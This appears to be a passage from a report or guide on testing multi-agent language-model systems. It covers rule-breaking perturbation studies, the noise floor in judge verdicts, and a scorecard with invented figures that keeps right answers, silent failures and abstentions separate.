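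Every task has an exact answer, so no judge is needed. Han ran 72 tasks in each of four software frameworks with one DeepSeek model, giving 288 sets of three runs. Breaking the rules on delivery, shared records or action always led to a wrong answer, because the design left no other way to reach the right one. But when Han broke the rule on evidence, the team still answered correctly in 43 of 72 runs. In the example above, the aggregator's instructions repeated the rule, so the aggregator itself discounted the copied story.

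Even that count understates how often the fault stayed hidden. Of the 29 failures, 24 ran out of tokens before answering, and 58 of the 72 runs were right with a larger token allowance. In a separate task, a team of agents had to assign five jobs under capacity limits. Two independently written solvers agreed on the correct answer in every case. The agents found the best assignment in 28 of 137 runs with a broken rule.

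Han then asked a language model to identify the broken rule. It succeeded in 26% of runs when given only what the agents said and the final action, and in 63% when also given internal records such as each agent's actual input. A diagnosis can be "supported", "ruled out" or "unknown", and removing records should never change "supported" to "ruled out" or the reverse. With the decisive records removed, a general prompt still produced one of those two verdicts in 576 of 768 cases.

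A prompt that specified the evidence required for each verdict reduced this to 53 of 533, but it returned usable output for only 78% of all cases, so Han treats that comparison as inconclusive. This prompt also performed less well outside the benchmark. Removing irrelevant records left the verdict unchanged in all 287 usable benchmark pairs, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from Co-STORM, a system built by other developers.

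Han's teams were small and had one broken rule at a time, so the 43 in 72 figure can't be used to estimate how often such faults stay hidden in deployed systems. The method is useful for the Banco Norte file because a rule can work or fail even when no rating is correct. A tester can check whether the contradictory note reached the agent that assesses capital, and whether the coordinator still had it when writing the summary.

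| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Whether the result is right | Lucky answers; files with no right answer |
| Checks from an executed solution | Whether agents made the required changes | Good solutions unlike the reference |
| Rule broken and restored | Whether one rule caused the failure | Several faults at once; faults outside the rules |
| Trace of the work | What agents read, when, and what they did next | Whether the final answer is sound |
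| Model judge | How well a reply explains a problem | Errors that match the judge's own biases |

### The noise floor

Any of these measures can vary between repeated runs under identical conditions. The amount of this variation is the noise floor, and a defect's effect is visible only if it is larger.

Suppose a team reviews the clean Banco Norte file many times, and the ratings differ in 20% of pairs of runs. If the ratings differ in 35% of pairs made up of one clean and one perturbed run, only the extra 15 percentage points are evidence that the defect mattered. The tester should also repeat the perturbed runs, because a defect may make a team's ratings vary more without changing its most common rating.

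A judge's verdicts can also vary when it grades the same work again. When Lai and colleagues reran their default judge on fixed work, it changed 246 of 22,938 verdicts (1.1%), 99 from fail to pass and 147 from pass to fail. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with 1,041 of the original verdicts (4.5%), and in 958 of those cases it passed work that the default judge had failed. This disagreement is well above the default judge's own variation and almost all in one direction, so it reflects Claude Opus 5's greater leniency rather than chance.

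Small differences between systems can disappear under this kind of check. Two runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same tasks, scored by different judges, had pass rates of 18.7% and 20.3%. Lai and colleagues attribute 1.5 points to the change of judge and 0.8 to variation between runs. Together these are large enough to account for the whole 1.6-point gap. Their sum exceeds it, presumably because they come from separate comparisons.

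### A scorecard with separate lines

A single score has to put a price on errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. A team then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above

c ÷ (1 + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses c points, a system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if an error loses 1 point and 80% if it loses 4. Plain accuracy sets c at zero, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Because errors harm some users more than others, testers should report right answers, silent failures and abstentions separately and let users choose their own penalties. Testers should also report running costs separately, since a team of agents can gain a little accuracy by making many more calls.

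The following scorecard uses invented figures for a single call and an ensemble like the one in the banking study. Half of the 100 perturbed files still have a correct rating, and the other half contain a contradiction that nothing in the file can settle.

| Measure | Single call | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| **50 files with a right rating** | | |
| Right, clean version (two runs) | 42, 40 | 43, 42 |
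| Right, perturbed version | 38 | 41 |
| Wrong, with no warning | 9 | 8 |
| Abstained needlessly | 3 | 1 |
| **50 files with no right rating** | | |
| Reported the contradiction and used the sound figures | 26 | 15 |
| Reported it but gave nothing useful | 4 | 3 |
| Gave a firm rating and did not mention it | 20 | 32 |
| **Model calls per file** | 1 | 4 |

The ensemble rated three more files correctly than the single call, but this is weak evidence because the single call's two clean runs differ by two files. The difference is much larger on the contradictory files, where the ensemble gave a firm rating without any warning 32 times, compared with 20 for the single call.

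Adding up the good replies would hide this and make the ranking depend on the mix of files. With 50 files that have a right rating and 50 that do not, the single call gives 64 good replies and the ensemble gives 56. If the split were 90 to 10, the same success rates would give the ensemble about 77 good replies and the single call about 74. A supervisor who often receives contradictory files should prefer the single call, which also uses a quarter as many calls. A supervisor whose files are merely misspelled would need a larger test before choosing the ensemble.
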